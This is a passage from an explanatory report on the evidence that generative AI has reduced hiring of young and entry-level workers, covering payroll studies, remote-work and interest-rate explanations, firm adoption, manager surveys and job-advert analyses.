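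The same study linked graduates to the content of university courses. After ChatGPT's release, those whose courses covered more material that language models can handle found their first jobs sooner. They also had higher estimated starting pay if they entered highly exposed jobs. We would expect the reverse if AI had simply made that knowledge worthless to employers. But the job-search figures leave out graduates who found no job within three years, so they miss some of those who did worst.

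Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept the pre-trend and attribute part of it to the pandemic. By mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth. It fell back to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, then dropped another 17 points by mid-2026. If the decline were only the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped at the pre-pandemic level.

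Yet the decline did not speed up when ChatGPT arrived. It was 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, or a little over 5 points a year, and 17 points over the following three and a half years, or a little under 5 points a year. If AI caused the later decline, it must have replaced an earlier cause and reduced employment at about the same rate. That is possible, but there is no sign of such a change in the employment figures alone.

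Iscenko and Curto Millet add that AI could hardly have caused the fall so quickly. By June 2023, almost half the fall among young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with the data protection that large companies want, came out only that August. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

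The Stanford group largely concedes this point. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a reply to critics, reports that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 after adjusting for shocks to whole firms. They think other causes explain at least part of the earlier fall. The adjusted estimates have since proved sensitive to changes in the data, but the household survey that Meng and Chen analysed points to an even later start. In that survey, the relative change for young workers in exposed occupations was close to zero up to June 2025 and then averaged about −0.127 from July 2025 to September 2026. A late start fits AI better than an early one, because by then the tools were more capable and more employers were using them. But the survey result is fragile, and shrinks to −0.020 when Meng and Chen give each combination of occupation, state and month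 equal weight.

### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler think many studies have blamed AI for the effects of remote work. A junior employee needs supervision and learns by watching colleagues, and both are harder at a distance. Employers with remote teams may therefore prefer people who already know the job. Remote work is common in largely the same occupations that AI affects. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for both remote work and AI exposure, and electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical.

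Exposure to remote work and exposure to AI each predict a smaller junior share of hires when analysed separately. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure, a typical difference between occupations, is associated with a fall in that share of 1.88 percentage points for remote work and 1.59 points for AI. When Lambert and Schindler put both into the same regression, the figure for remote work falls only to 1.57 points, while the figure for AI drops to 0.45 and is no longer statistically significant.

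Lambert and Schindler also found that, among employers with similar exposure to both AI and remote work, those that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted further away from beginners, by about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. They had no comparable measure of actual AI use, so they could not test AI in the same way.

Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, believes that juniors suffer when senior colleagues work from home, but he told Fortune (2026) that the paper has "only very indirect measures of remote work" and measures AI even less well.

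Brynjolfsson and colleagues borrowed Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work and found that it reduced the gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They then followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could in the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The two groups may disagree because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles, while Brynjolfsson's group used payroll records. Lambert and Schindler also define juniors by the seniority of the job and the worker's previous experience, while Brynjolfsson's group defines them by age. Remote work can't be the only cause, because exposed young workers also did worse in jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and file clerk.

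Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) give remote work a larger role. In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, a New York Fed article, they estimate that it explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates between 2017–19 and 2022–24. Young graduates' unemployment rose by almost 1 percentage point in occupations suited to remote work. In other occupations, it rose relative to older graduates' unemployment in 2020 but soon returned to normal. The pattern remained when they controlled for AI exposure.

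The 64% is a rough calculation that assumes remote work caused the rise in jobs suited to remote work. The economists have more convincing evidence, from one Fortune 500 company, of how this might happen. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed and more once they reopened, but it still preferred experienced people for teams spread across several places. A weak economy would not explain why the same employer treated those teams differently.

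Remote work probably did make employers less willing to hire beginners, but it is a weaker explanation for why the gap in the payroll data kept widening into 2026, long after the big shift to remote work. Remote work and AI may also reinforce each other. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

### Two ways to read the education result

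Education makes far more difference than any other control, cutting the gap roughly in half, to 9.1 points.

One explanation is that something other than AI has damaged the job market for graduates. For example, the pandemic disrupted schools and universities, and employers may find recent graduates less well prepared. Occupations exposed to AI employ many graduates, so they would be affected most. The unadjusted gap would then overstate AI's effect by including the effects of graduates' weaker skills or of lower demand for them, and the smaller figure would be more accurate.

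The other explanation is that AI is particularly good at work that depends on knowledge from formal education. If so, an occupation's share of graduates partly measures its exposure to AI, and controlling for that share removes some of the effect the economists want to measure. The larger figure would then be closer to the truth.

The regression can't separate these explanations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. The data also contain no comparison group of graduate jobs that AI barely affects, because graduates make up at most 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

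Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment grew in those least exposed to AI and fell in those most exposed, and the gap extended to workers up to age 30. Poor preparation among graduates can't easily explain that. Among occupations where more than 70% have degrees, young people's employment fell overall and exposure mattered less, as one would expect if the market for graduates had weakened generally. Both explanations may therefore be partly right.

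### Employers that adopt AI and employers that don't

Comparing employers that use AI with employers that don't is more direct than using exposure scores. The Stanford group can't do this with ADP's records, which hide the names of firms, but it did compare states by their use of Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and the decline was smallest in the states with the lightest use. This is only suggestive, since states that use a lot of AI also differ in other ways, such as how many technology companies they have.

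Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, identified firms that had adopted generative AI from their job adverts. They searched for adverts that mentioned generative AI and used a language model to pick out those recruiting someone to build or run it inside the company. A firm counted as an adopter if it had posted at least one such advert by March 2025. Of about 281,000 US firms, 10,433 (3.7%) were adopters, and they accounted for about 16% of employment in the sample.

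Junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than at the other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015, and that trend did not change. The fall among juniors was mostly due to slower hiring and was larger in exposed occupations. It also remained when the economists compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes any shock that affects both groups equally.

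One difficulty is that the decline began in early 2023, when many of these firms had not yet posted their first AI job. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers expected AI to take over junior work and stopped hiring in advance, but the firms may also have shared some other problem. To check, the economists lined up firms by the date of their first AI advert and found no significant difference in the eight quarters before it. Junior employment started to fall about two quarters after the advert and was 8% lower after eight. They also found no sign that juniors at adopters were unusually sensitive to changes in monetary policy.

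Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* asked people in Denmark about their use of AI instead of inferring it. The surveys, in late 2023 and 2024, covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, and the answers were linked to official records of jobs and pay. In the latest version of the study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), workers said chatbots made them more productive. Even so, the earlier version found that any effect on earnings and hours was smaller than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch, and it found no effect in early-career jobs or among the heaviest users.

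The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. If juniors make up a tenth of a workplace's staff and their number falls by 9%, total hours fall by only 0.9%, which is within the range the Danish study allows. A comparison of workers' earnings also leaves out people who never get hired. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is also a smaller commitment than recruiting someone to build AI into the business. But the Danish results count against a large effect of AI on young workers, particularly because the decline in early-career employment in Denmark was unrelated to adoption.

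In a footnote, Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise four reasons Chandar and the economist Klein Teeselink give for why such comparisons can mislead. One is that firms don't adopt AI at random. An expanding company may adopt it to keep up with demand, and one cutting costs may adopt it to save on staff. These two cases would distort the comparison in opposite directions.

Measures of adoption are also poor. Employees may use ChatGPT without their employer advertising an AI job, so Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison group includes firms where AI is in daily use. This would normally make the estimated effect too small. A third problem is that an employer who expects AI to do junior work next year may stop hiring now. If firms that have not adopted AI do the same, the comparison will miss much of the effect.

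The remaining problem is that adopters affect other firms, which economists call general equilibrium effects. Suppose an adopter and a non-adopter each employ 100 juniors. The adopter cuts its number to 91, and the non-adopter hires the nine people the adopter would have employed. Comparing the two firms shows a gap of 18 jobs, although the total number of juniors in work hasn't changed. The comparison could also understate the loss of jobs. If the adopter took customers from the non-adopter, which then cut its junior staff too, the gap would be small even though both firms employed fewer juniors.

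Different kinds of AI may have different effects too. Meng and Chen cite research by Baird and colleagues that links adoption of Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

### How far the evidence establishes causation

The most specific evidence for AI as a cause comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to compare occupations by how much people used AI to automate work and how much they used it to complement their own. Where automation use was one standard deviation higher, employment growth among 22 to 25 year-olds was almost 10 points lower, and the association weakened with age. Complementary use had no significant association with young workers' employment. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce this pattern. However, Meng and Chen made a similar comparison using the household survey, and their results were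 too imprecise to confirm it. The pattern could also have another cause, since the jobs that people hand over to AI may also be easy to standardise or send abroad.

AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some exposed occupations, most likely from about 2024. The continued decline after interest rates fell, the results from adopting firms and the pattern of automation use all support this. The case that AI caused the fall in 2022 and 2023 is weak, because exposed jobs were already deteriorating and few employers had reorganized their work around AI. No study has isolated AI's contribution well enough to measure its share of the 19% gap, and an estimate that accounts for education, remote work and interest rates together can't rule out a share of zero.

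## Why would AI affect beginners before experienced workers?

In early studies of generative AI at work, novices and weaker performers gained the most. Yet employers in occupations exposed to AI have since hired fewer beginners, while employment of experienced workers there has grown. The best-supported explanation is that beginners do more of the standard tasks that employers are willing to give to AI. There is weaker evidence that AI replaces knowledge from books more easily than knowledge from practice, and that AI-written applications make it harder for good beginners to stand out.

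### Why more productive novices can mean fewer novices

The best-known early study is by the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, who followed 5,179 customer support agents while a large support operation introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and the less experienced and less skilled agents improved most. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that the assistant did little for the most skilled agents but led weaker agents to communicate more like the skilled ones. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found a similar pattern in a randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, where the agents with the lowest customer ratings beforehand improved their ratings most.

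In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang tested 453 experienced, college-educated professionals in early 2023, including marketers, grant writers and consultants. Each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email, and a random half could use ChatGPT for the second. Those with ChatGPT took about 16 minutes instead of 27, and the quality of their work was 18% higher. People who had scored poorly on the first task raised their grades by one or two points on a seven-point scale, while those who had scored well kept their grades and only saved time. The low scorers were also experienced, so the customer support study is better evidence about beginners.

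The writing experiment also suggests why such gains might not protect anyone's job. Most people with ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing, and their work scored no higher than ChatGPT's raw output. The weaker writers had caught up by handing the task to ChatGPT, and an employer could get much the same text without them. Noy and Zhang ask whether a company would do better with one senior advertising manager guiding ChatGPT or with ten juniors writing prompts and editing the results, but their experiment could not answer that.

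Even if beginners are still needed, higher productivity can reduce hiring when demand for their work grows slowly. Suppose a support centre has 20 beginners, who each answer four routine queries an hour, and 10 experienced agents, who deal with complaints. An AI assistant then lets each beginner answer five queries an hour but doesn't help with complaints. The centre now needs only 16 beginners to answer the same 80 queries an hour. If the number of queries grows by 10%, it needs 18, and it needs all 20 again only if the number grows by 25%. It needs 10 experienced agents in every case.

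Each routine query now costs a fifth less to answer, so the outcome depends on how much more service customers want when the price falls. Noy and Zhang think demand for programming could grow massively if it became cheaper, but they are less sure about advertising.

Beginners lose out in the example only because the experienced agents do different work. If everyone answered the same queries, the assistant could have the opposite effect. A beginner who earns $20 an hour and answers four queries in that time costs the centre $5 per query. An experienced agent who earns $27 and answers six costs $4.50. If the assistant helps the beginner answer five, the beginner's cost falls to $4 per query, and the centre should prefer beginners. The early studies therefore don't contradict the fall in hiring, but productivity alone doesn't explain it. There must also be a reason AI affects beginners' work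 more than their senior colleagues' work.

*Empowering Business Transformation* reports that the assistant in the customer support study lowered staff turnover. That may be good for the agents, but it could reduce hiring, because an employer that loses fewer people has fewer vacancies for newcomers.

### Knowledge from books and knowledge from practice

Beginners may be more exposed because they have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach, such as accounting rules or the syntax of a programming language. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, such as a sense of which figures in a client's accounts need a second look. Language models learn from text, so they may replace much of what a new accounting graduate like Ines learned at university. The same models may make an experienced auditor more productive, because the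 auditor can tell when the output is wrong.

Noy and Zhang's follow-up survey fits this idea. Two weeks after the experiment, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked knowledge specific to their customers or products. But companies can give the software that information, as Noy and Zhang point out, and tacit knowledge protects workers less once somebody has written it down.

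Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for the pattern in the payroll data. They used a language model to score 7,514 job titles, with their descriptions, from 1 to 10 for reliance on codified knowledge and, separately, on tacit knowledge. They then split occupations into above and below average on each score. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

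The result for beginners loses statistical significance when the economists control for the share of graduates in each occupation, so it may only reflect a weaker job market for graduates. The result for experienced workers still holds with that control, but it depends on a questionable definition of tacit knowledge. In their instructions to the language model, the economists classed medicine as codified, because medical schools teach it, and therapy as tacit, because therapists learn from their patients. They also classed persuasion, negotiation and service orientation as tacit, but these are general skills, which some 22-year-olds have and some 50-year-olds lack. Employment of experienced workers may have grown in these occupations because the work involves dealing with people, rather than because it takes years of practice.

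The way people use AI provides clearer evidence. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations where people used Claude more for automation, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues' figures for older workers show that this association fades quickly with age. The table shows the difference in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026, in percentage points, between occupations one standard deviation apart in each kind of use. Standard errors are in brackets.

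| Age | Automation use | Complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 (1.8) | +1.6 (2.1) |
| 26–30 | −3.6 (1.3) | +1.0 (1.9) |
| 31–34 | −1.7 (1.1) | +1.4 (1.5) |
| 35–40 | −1.4 (1.1) | +0.4 (1.4) |
| 41–49 | −0.8 (1.0) | +2.4 (1.0) |
| 50 and over | −0.6 (0.9) | +1.5 (0.8) |

The figure for automation use is about a third as large at ages 26 to 30 as at 22 to 25, and close to zero above 40. Complementary use is associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40. More recent data on Claude use give similar results, with a figure of −8.4 points for automation use among the youngest workers.

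We would expect this pattern if AI did beginners' tasks in their place and helped experienced people with theirs. But the data don't record who used to do the tasks that people now hand to Claude. If employers stopped hiring in the occupations with the most automation, the youngest group would also shrink most, because it depends most on new hires.

If AI does replace codified knowledge more easily, it matters how a beginner learns a second field. Someone who learns it only from courses gains more of the knowledge that AI can easily supply. Karl, the biology graduate who kept a theatre's books, has had to deal with missing receipts and late payments, and that experience might protect him better than a bookkeeping certificate would.

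### Which entry-level tasks managers would give to AI

For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked 1,435 German firms when they would choose AI over a beginner. The survey went to chief executives between June and August 2026. About half the firms were in manufacturing and half in the information economy, which includes IT, media and services such as tax advice. The median firm had 38 employees.

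Each manager imagined that their company had a lasting need for more of the work that entry-level employees typically do. For 730 randomly chosen firms, the questionnaire described this as standardised work, such as maintaining data, doing simple research or handling recurring customer enquiries. For the other 705, it described work that requires judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving, such as preparing individual recommendations. The managers then rated how likely they would be to use AI for these tasks instead of hiring another entry-level employee, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

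On average, managers leaned slightly towards AI for standardised work, with a rating of 3.2, and slightly towards hiring for complex work, where the rating was 0.54 points lower after adjusting for differences between firms and respondents. This gap did not differ significantly by sector or firm size. Managers also thought it more important for a person to check AI's output on complex tasks, but only by 0.15 points, since they already rated checking at 4.3 for standardised ones.

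Rost and Stephany argue that this result helps to separate two explanations. If firms needed fewer juniors only because AI made each one more productive, task complexity shouldn't matter. It did matter, as expected if AI takes over particular tasks.

However, the experiment varied the task but not the worker. Rost and Stephany did not ask whether managers would also use AI in place of an experienced employee who did standardised work. Managers also couldn't give the complex work to an experienced person, which some might have preferred to either option. Unless beginners do more of the standardised work, the result doesn't explain why they suffer first. It is plausible that they do, because juniors have usually done the drafting, summarising and simple analysis, and learned from it, but the survey didn't measure who does which work.

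Complexity may also protect beginners less in the future. Managers were more willing to choose AI over a new employee if their firms already used it for more purposes. Those whose firms used two more kinds of AI application rated their willingness about half a point higher, a difference roughly as large as the effect of complexity. This is only a correlation, but it suggests managers' willingness could grow as firms adopt more AI.

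Before reading about the imagined tasks, the managers said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years. More than 60% expected no effect. For entry-level employees, 31% expected to hire fewer and 5.5% expected to hire more. For experienced employees, 25% expected to hire fewer and 10% expected to hire more. Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would expect AI to increase the hiring of experienced people, but on balance these managers expected it to reduce the need for both groups, especially beginners.

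Some of these expectations may have little to do with AI. Among firms that reported falling revenue and expected a further fall, 42% thought AI would reduce their hiring of beginners, compared with 29% of firms whose revenue was neither steadily rising nor steadily falling. A firm that is short of money may be quicker to use AI to save on staff, or its managers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

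### AI-written applications and unproven applicants

AI can also make it harder for beginners to get hired, even before employers use AI to do any work. Employers can't observe an applicant's ability directly, so they look for signals of it. In economics, a signal is informative if it takes effort to produce, but less effort for able people. A tailored application used to be such a signal, because people who understood the job could write one more easily. Experienced applicants can also point to past work, but beginners have less to show.

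In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024 on Freelancer.com, a website where freelancers bid for work. The jobs attracted 2.7 million applications, each with a price and a short written proposal. The economists used a language model to score the proposals, mainly on how closely they fitted the job. A proposal got no credit for fit if it was almost identical to another by the same applicant.

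Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the price by about $26. For jobs posted after late March 2024, it helped only as much as a price cut of about $15. Freelancers with better proposals had also been more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating, but this was no longer true. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the higher-scoring ones tended to come from people who had spent less time on them.

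Galdin and Silbert then used the data from before ChatGPT to simulate a market in which proposals reveal nothing about ability. Freelancers in the top fifth by ability won jobs 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth won them 14% more often. The loss to newcomers as a group was modest. Freelancers who had never won a job on the site were hired 6.7% less often, while those with a high reputation were hired 2.2% more often. Able newcomers have the most to lose, because employers can no longer distinguish them from weak ones.

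The share of posted jobs that employers filled hardly changed in the simulation. Weaker signals mostly affect who gets hired, so they can explain a large fall in the number of young people hired only if employers respond by choosing experienced workers instead. Real employers on Freelancer.com did not turn away from newcomers. After ChatGPT's release, newcomers' share of all applications rose from 13% to 21%, and their share of the applications that employers appear to have considered rose from 8% to 15%.

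The evidence also comes from jobs that take a few hours or days. An employer filling a permanent position can interview applicants and look at their degrees, and probably relies less on what they write. And it isn't obvious why the problem would be worse in occupations exposed to AI, since people can use ChatGPT to apply for any kind of job.

However, the timing could help explain part of the early decline in hiring. Good proposals began to lose value soon after ChatGPT's release, and lost more after the website introduced its writing tool in April 2023. Few employers had reorganised their work around AI by then, but applicants could start using it without waiting for them.

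Weaker signals are a particular problem for a beginner with several fields, who has more to prove. Karl could once have written a letter explaining how his work on the laboratory's database applied to a company's problem, and the effort would have counted in his favour. Any applicant can now produce a similar letter in seconds, so Karl would do better to show the employer the database.

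## What do employers now ask of new hires?

US employers have moved hiring away from work that AI can speed up and rewritten some of the jobs they still advertise. They also ask for AI skills much more often than they did two years ago. But there is little evidence that entry-level jobs have become broader, and some reasons for longer lists of requirements are unrelated to AI.

The number of job adverts reveals little about what employers want new hires to do. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (New York Fed, Liberty Street Economics, 2026) compared US adverts for occupations more and less exposed to AI. Hiring had slowed since ChatGPT's release, but the comparison showed little sign of a separate decline due to AI. Research on the text of adverts is more informative.

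### Different jobs and rewritten jobs

In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used language models to read 9.4 million US job adverts. They drew these from the more than 188 million that Lightcast collected between January 2021 and June 2025, taking a random 5% from each occupation, industry and seniority group in each half-year.

One model listed three to ten tasks from each advert, using only what the employer had written. A second model scored each task 0, 0.5 or 1 on the scale used by Eloundou and colleagues. Tasks linked to specialised skills counted double. An advert for a senior consultant who builds web applications scored 0.87, and one for a retail sales associate scored 0.07.

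The second model applied the same standard to every advert, so changes in the average come from what employers wrote, not from improvements in AI. The average peaked at 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378 during 2023 and then partly recovered. It was 0.404 for the period before ChatGPT's release and 0.389 for the period after, a fall of about 4%. The percentages below are shares of this small fall.

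The average exposure of advertised jobs to AI can fall because employers advertise different jobs or because they change the tasks in the same jobs.

| Job | Share of adverts before | Share after | Exposure before | Exposure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing assistant | 50% | 40% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Shop supervisor | 50% | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Average exposure falls by 0.08, from 0.40 to 0.32. If only the mix of jobs had changed, it would have fallen by 0.04, to 0.36. If employers had rewritten the marketing job but the mix had stayed the same, it would have fallen by 0.05, to 0.35. These two effects add up to 0.09, which is 0.01 more than the actual fall, because the rewritten job now makes up a smaller share of adverts. This 0.01 difference is called the interaction.

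Wang and colleagues made the same calculation for thousands of combinations of occupation, industry and seniority, comparing each quarter with 2021. They then added up the size of each part from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, ignoring its sign. In the example, this gives 40% for the mix of jobs, 50% for rewriting and 10% for the interaction. The table shows their results.

| Adverts | Different mix of jobs | Rewritten tasks | Interaction |
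|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.0% | 39.5% | 8.5% |
| Junior | 60.2% | 18.2% | 21.6% |
| Intermediate | 47.7% | 45.0% | 7.3% |
| Senior | 70.8% | 24.0% | 5.2% |

The economists describe the 52% and 39.5% as shares of the fall in exposure. Strictly, they are shares only if all three parts are negative, and in the example one part, the interaction, is positive.

Interest rates could explain part of the change in the mix of jobs, since exposed jobs are common in finance and technology. When Wang and colleagues repeated the calculation within each industry, the change was smaller but did not disappear. The return to the office also contributed a little, because remote jobs are much more exposed than others and their share of adverts fell from 6.1% to 5.1%.

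Both explanations account less easily for the rewriting, because it was about as large when measured within industries. It began around the third quarter of 2023, when AI products for large companies were becoming available. That timing fits AI as a cause, though Wang and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the rewriting.

### Junior and senior adverts

Employers changed senior hiring first. The mix of senior jobs began to shift towards work less exposed to AI in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so something other than ChatGPT must have started the shift.

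In junior hiring, the rewriting of job adverts alone accounts for less than a fifth of the change in AI exposure. The interaction between rewriting and changes in the mix of jobs is unusually large, and much of it comes from employers advertising more junior jobs of the kinds whose exposure was falling. Among the most exposed occupations, exposure also fell furthest in junior adverts. A beginner who looks only at job titles could miss these changes, because the same title may now cover different work.

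These results cover only some of the jobs open to beginners. Lightcast labels an advert junior if the employer clearly describes the job that way, which was true of 7% of the sample. It classes adverts that don't clearly state a level as intermediate, and these make up 87%. Many first jobs are probably in this intermediate group, where rewriting mattered almost as much as the change in the mix of jobs. The junior group also includes internships, whose share of junior adverts rose from 10.2% to 11.9%.

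Senior adverts had an average AI exposure of 0.58, compared with 0.43 for junior ones. Like the occupation scores, this measure does not separate automation from complementary use, so the gap does not show whether AI is more likely to replace senior or junior workers.

### Whether the rewritten jobs are broader

A job's exposure can fall whether the job becomes broader, narrower or neither. Suppose the marketing assistant's advert lists five equally important tasks, of which three score 1 and two score 0, giving an exposure of 0.6. Exposure would fall to 0.5 if the employer dropped an exposed task (leaving two out of four), added a task that AI cannot do (making three out of six), or replaced an exposed task with one that scores 0.5. The job would become narrower in the first case, broader in the second and neither in the third. Wang and colleagues do not report which of these changes is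 most common.

Employers in China do not seem to have rewritten jobs in the same direction. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 752.6 million adverts posted on five recruitment websites between January 2022 and June 2026. On the three sites with the most consistent coverage, average exposure to AI fell by 0.012 between late 2023 and April 2026. It fell because employers advertised fewer jobs in exposed occupations. Adverts within occupations became slightly more exposed, and average exposure would have risen by 0.012 if the mix of occupations had stayed the same.

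The two countries may really differ, but the studies also used different methods. Wang and colleagues scored the tasks in each advert afresh, while Chen and colleagues matched adverts to a fixed catalogue of phrases and used a later starting point.

The Chinese catalogue separates the tasks a worker will do from the requirements an applicant must meet, which makes it useful for studying breadth. Better-paid accounting jobs are broader. Core accounting and tax work makes up 68% of the tasks mentioned in the lowest-paid adverts for accountants, but 49% in those offering 30,000 to 50,000 yuan a month, where compliance, data analysis and administration take up more of the job. About half of the adverts offering 12,000 yuan or more require a certificate, compared with 28% of the lowest-paid. These figures compare jobs at one time, so they don't show that accounting has become broader. For Java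 developers, the mix of tasks hardly varies with the experience required.

Job adverts in Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg asked for a wider range of skills in 2023 than in 2018. In *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms*, Feimi, Gathmann and colleagues (2026) sorted the skills in 75 million adverts into eight groups, such as data, leadership and social skills, and found that the average number of groups per advert rose by 7.3%. But they estimate that as an occupation became more exposed to AI, employers asked more often for AI, prediction and data skills and less often for social skills, with no clear change in demand for judgement or leadership. They conclude that AI narrows the mix of skills around a technical core.

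Their data end in 2023, and their measure of exposure covers many kinds of AI besides language models, so the results mostly describe the period before companies widely used generative AI. The OECD, with data up to 2022, found that demand for management, business and digital skills had fallen in the workplaces most exposed to AI. Neither result supports the idea that AI was already making jobs broader.

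In *Fixing the ‘bottom rung’*, Koh (2026) reports that Singapore's business associations and recruiters now expect junior developers to check AI-written code for security and logic instead of writing routine code. Junior finance executives used to consolidate spreadsheets, but now verify the AI's output, investigate discrepancies and decide what to do about them. The head of the Singapore Business Federation also mentions dealing with clients and solving problems that involve several departments.

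Dealing with clients would make a junior's job broader. Most of the other changes make the job harder within the same field, since a person needs to know more accounting to find a mistake in a reconciliation than to do a routine reconciliation. These descriptions come from organisations that represent employers, and nobody has counted how many junior jobs have changed in these ways.

### Larger projects for freelancers

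The most direct evidence of broader work comes from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares AI-related projects on the site with other projects there. A project counted as AI-related if the client asked for AI skills, required AI tools or wanted someone to improve AI's output. The researchers work for Upwork and OpenAI, which both have an interest in showing that AI creates work for people.

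AI-related projects contained 3.35 different tasks on average, compared with 3.19 for other projects. That is about one extra task for every six projects. Clients were more likely to ask for three or four tasks on AI-related projects and less likely to ask for one or two, but no more likely to ask for five or more.

The difference in project size was much larger. Fixed-price budgets were 52% higher for AI-related projects than for others in the same category of work and month. On hourly contracts, freelancers worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days, but clients offered an hourly rate only 1.5% higher. Clients seem to be buying more work at nearly the same price per hour, so the larger budgets are not evidence that breadth itself raises pay.

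Clients also combined tasks in less familiar ways. Chin and colleagues called a pair of tasks uncommon if it appeared in fewer than 200 adverts before generative AI. Such pairs made up 8.4% of the pairs in the average AI-related project, compared with 2.4% in other projects. Clients had asked for nearly all of the individual tasks before. The largest group of uncommon pairs combined an AI task with a traditional one.

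This supports part of Ng's argument that AI leads to broader roles, but the comparison is between different projects, not the same projects before and after AI. Clients who ask for AI may have had bigger projects anyway. The combinations are also often within one field. For example, a video specialist could handle AI-generated video, editing and motion graphics without learning a second field.

Clients have cut back on some simpler work. Adverts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork adverts overall between early 2023 and early 2025. Across 63 categories of work, those with the most ChatGPT use relative to their original share of Upwork adverts tended to lose share. There were 20 exceptions, so ChatGPT is not simply replacing freelancers in everything it can do. The study does not report how experienced the hired freelancers were, and clients with large projects may prefer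 freelancers with a long record on the site.

### How many employers ask for AI skills

In June 2026, 75% of US tech job adverts required AI fluency, according to data from the US tech jobs site Dice cited in Okoone's *AI fluency is becoming a baseline requirement for US technology roles*. CIO Dive puts Dice's May figure at 73%, up from 15% in January 2024, and describes it as the share of adverts with at least one AI skill. If both figures use the same definition, "requiring fluency" may mean only that the advert mentioned one AI skill.

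Counts of job adverts that mention AI skills vary widely outside technology. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) puts the share at 2.5% of all US adverts. The *AI Readiness Report*, which uses data from the company FrogHire.ai, gives 19.1% for early 2026. For entry-level jobs, Collab365 cites figures from Handshake, a recruitment site for students, and College Help Guide (2026) cites the National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE).

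| Jobs | Source of the count | Date | Share with AI skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tech jobs | Dice | June 2026 | 75% |
| All US jobs | Lightcast | 2026 AI Index | 2.5% |
| All jobs | FrogHire.ai | First quarter of 2026 | 19.1% |
| Entry-level jobs | FrogHire.ai | First quarter of 2026 | 13.8% |
| Early-career full-time jobs | Handshake | March 2026 | 4.2% |
| Internships | Handshake | March 2026 | 10.3% |
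| Entry-level jobs | NACE | Spring 2026 | More than a third |

The entry-level figures range from about 4% to more than a third, so no single figure reliably measures what beginners face. They vary with which words count as an AI skill and which employers are included. The upward trend is more consistent, as Handshake's figures nearly doubled in a year and NACE's nearly tripled between autumn 2025 and spring 2026.

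According to FrogHire.ai, 8.3% of entry-level job adverts and 9.3% of all adverts mentioned AI skills in early 2025. A year later, the figures were 13.8% and 19.1%. Employers are asking for AI skills in more entry-level adverts, but the increase has been larger in adverts for more experienced workers.

Requirements like these are weak evidence for or against being a generalist. A software engineer who learns to use an AI assistant has not learned a second field. In Dice's data, demand grew fastest for more specialised skills. It rose by 638% in a year for enterprise integration (connecting a company's software systems) and by 503% for skills in AI agents. Such increases often start from very small numbers, but they do not suggest that technology companies have stopped looking for specialists.

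More demand for AI skills doesn't necessarily mean more work for people in jobs exposed to AI. The IMF's *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work* (2026) reports that, after five years, employment in occupations vulnerable to AI was 3.6% lower in regions with high demand for AI skills than in regions with lower demand.

### Why employers lengthen their lists

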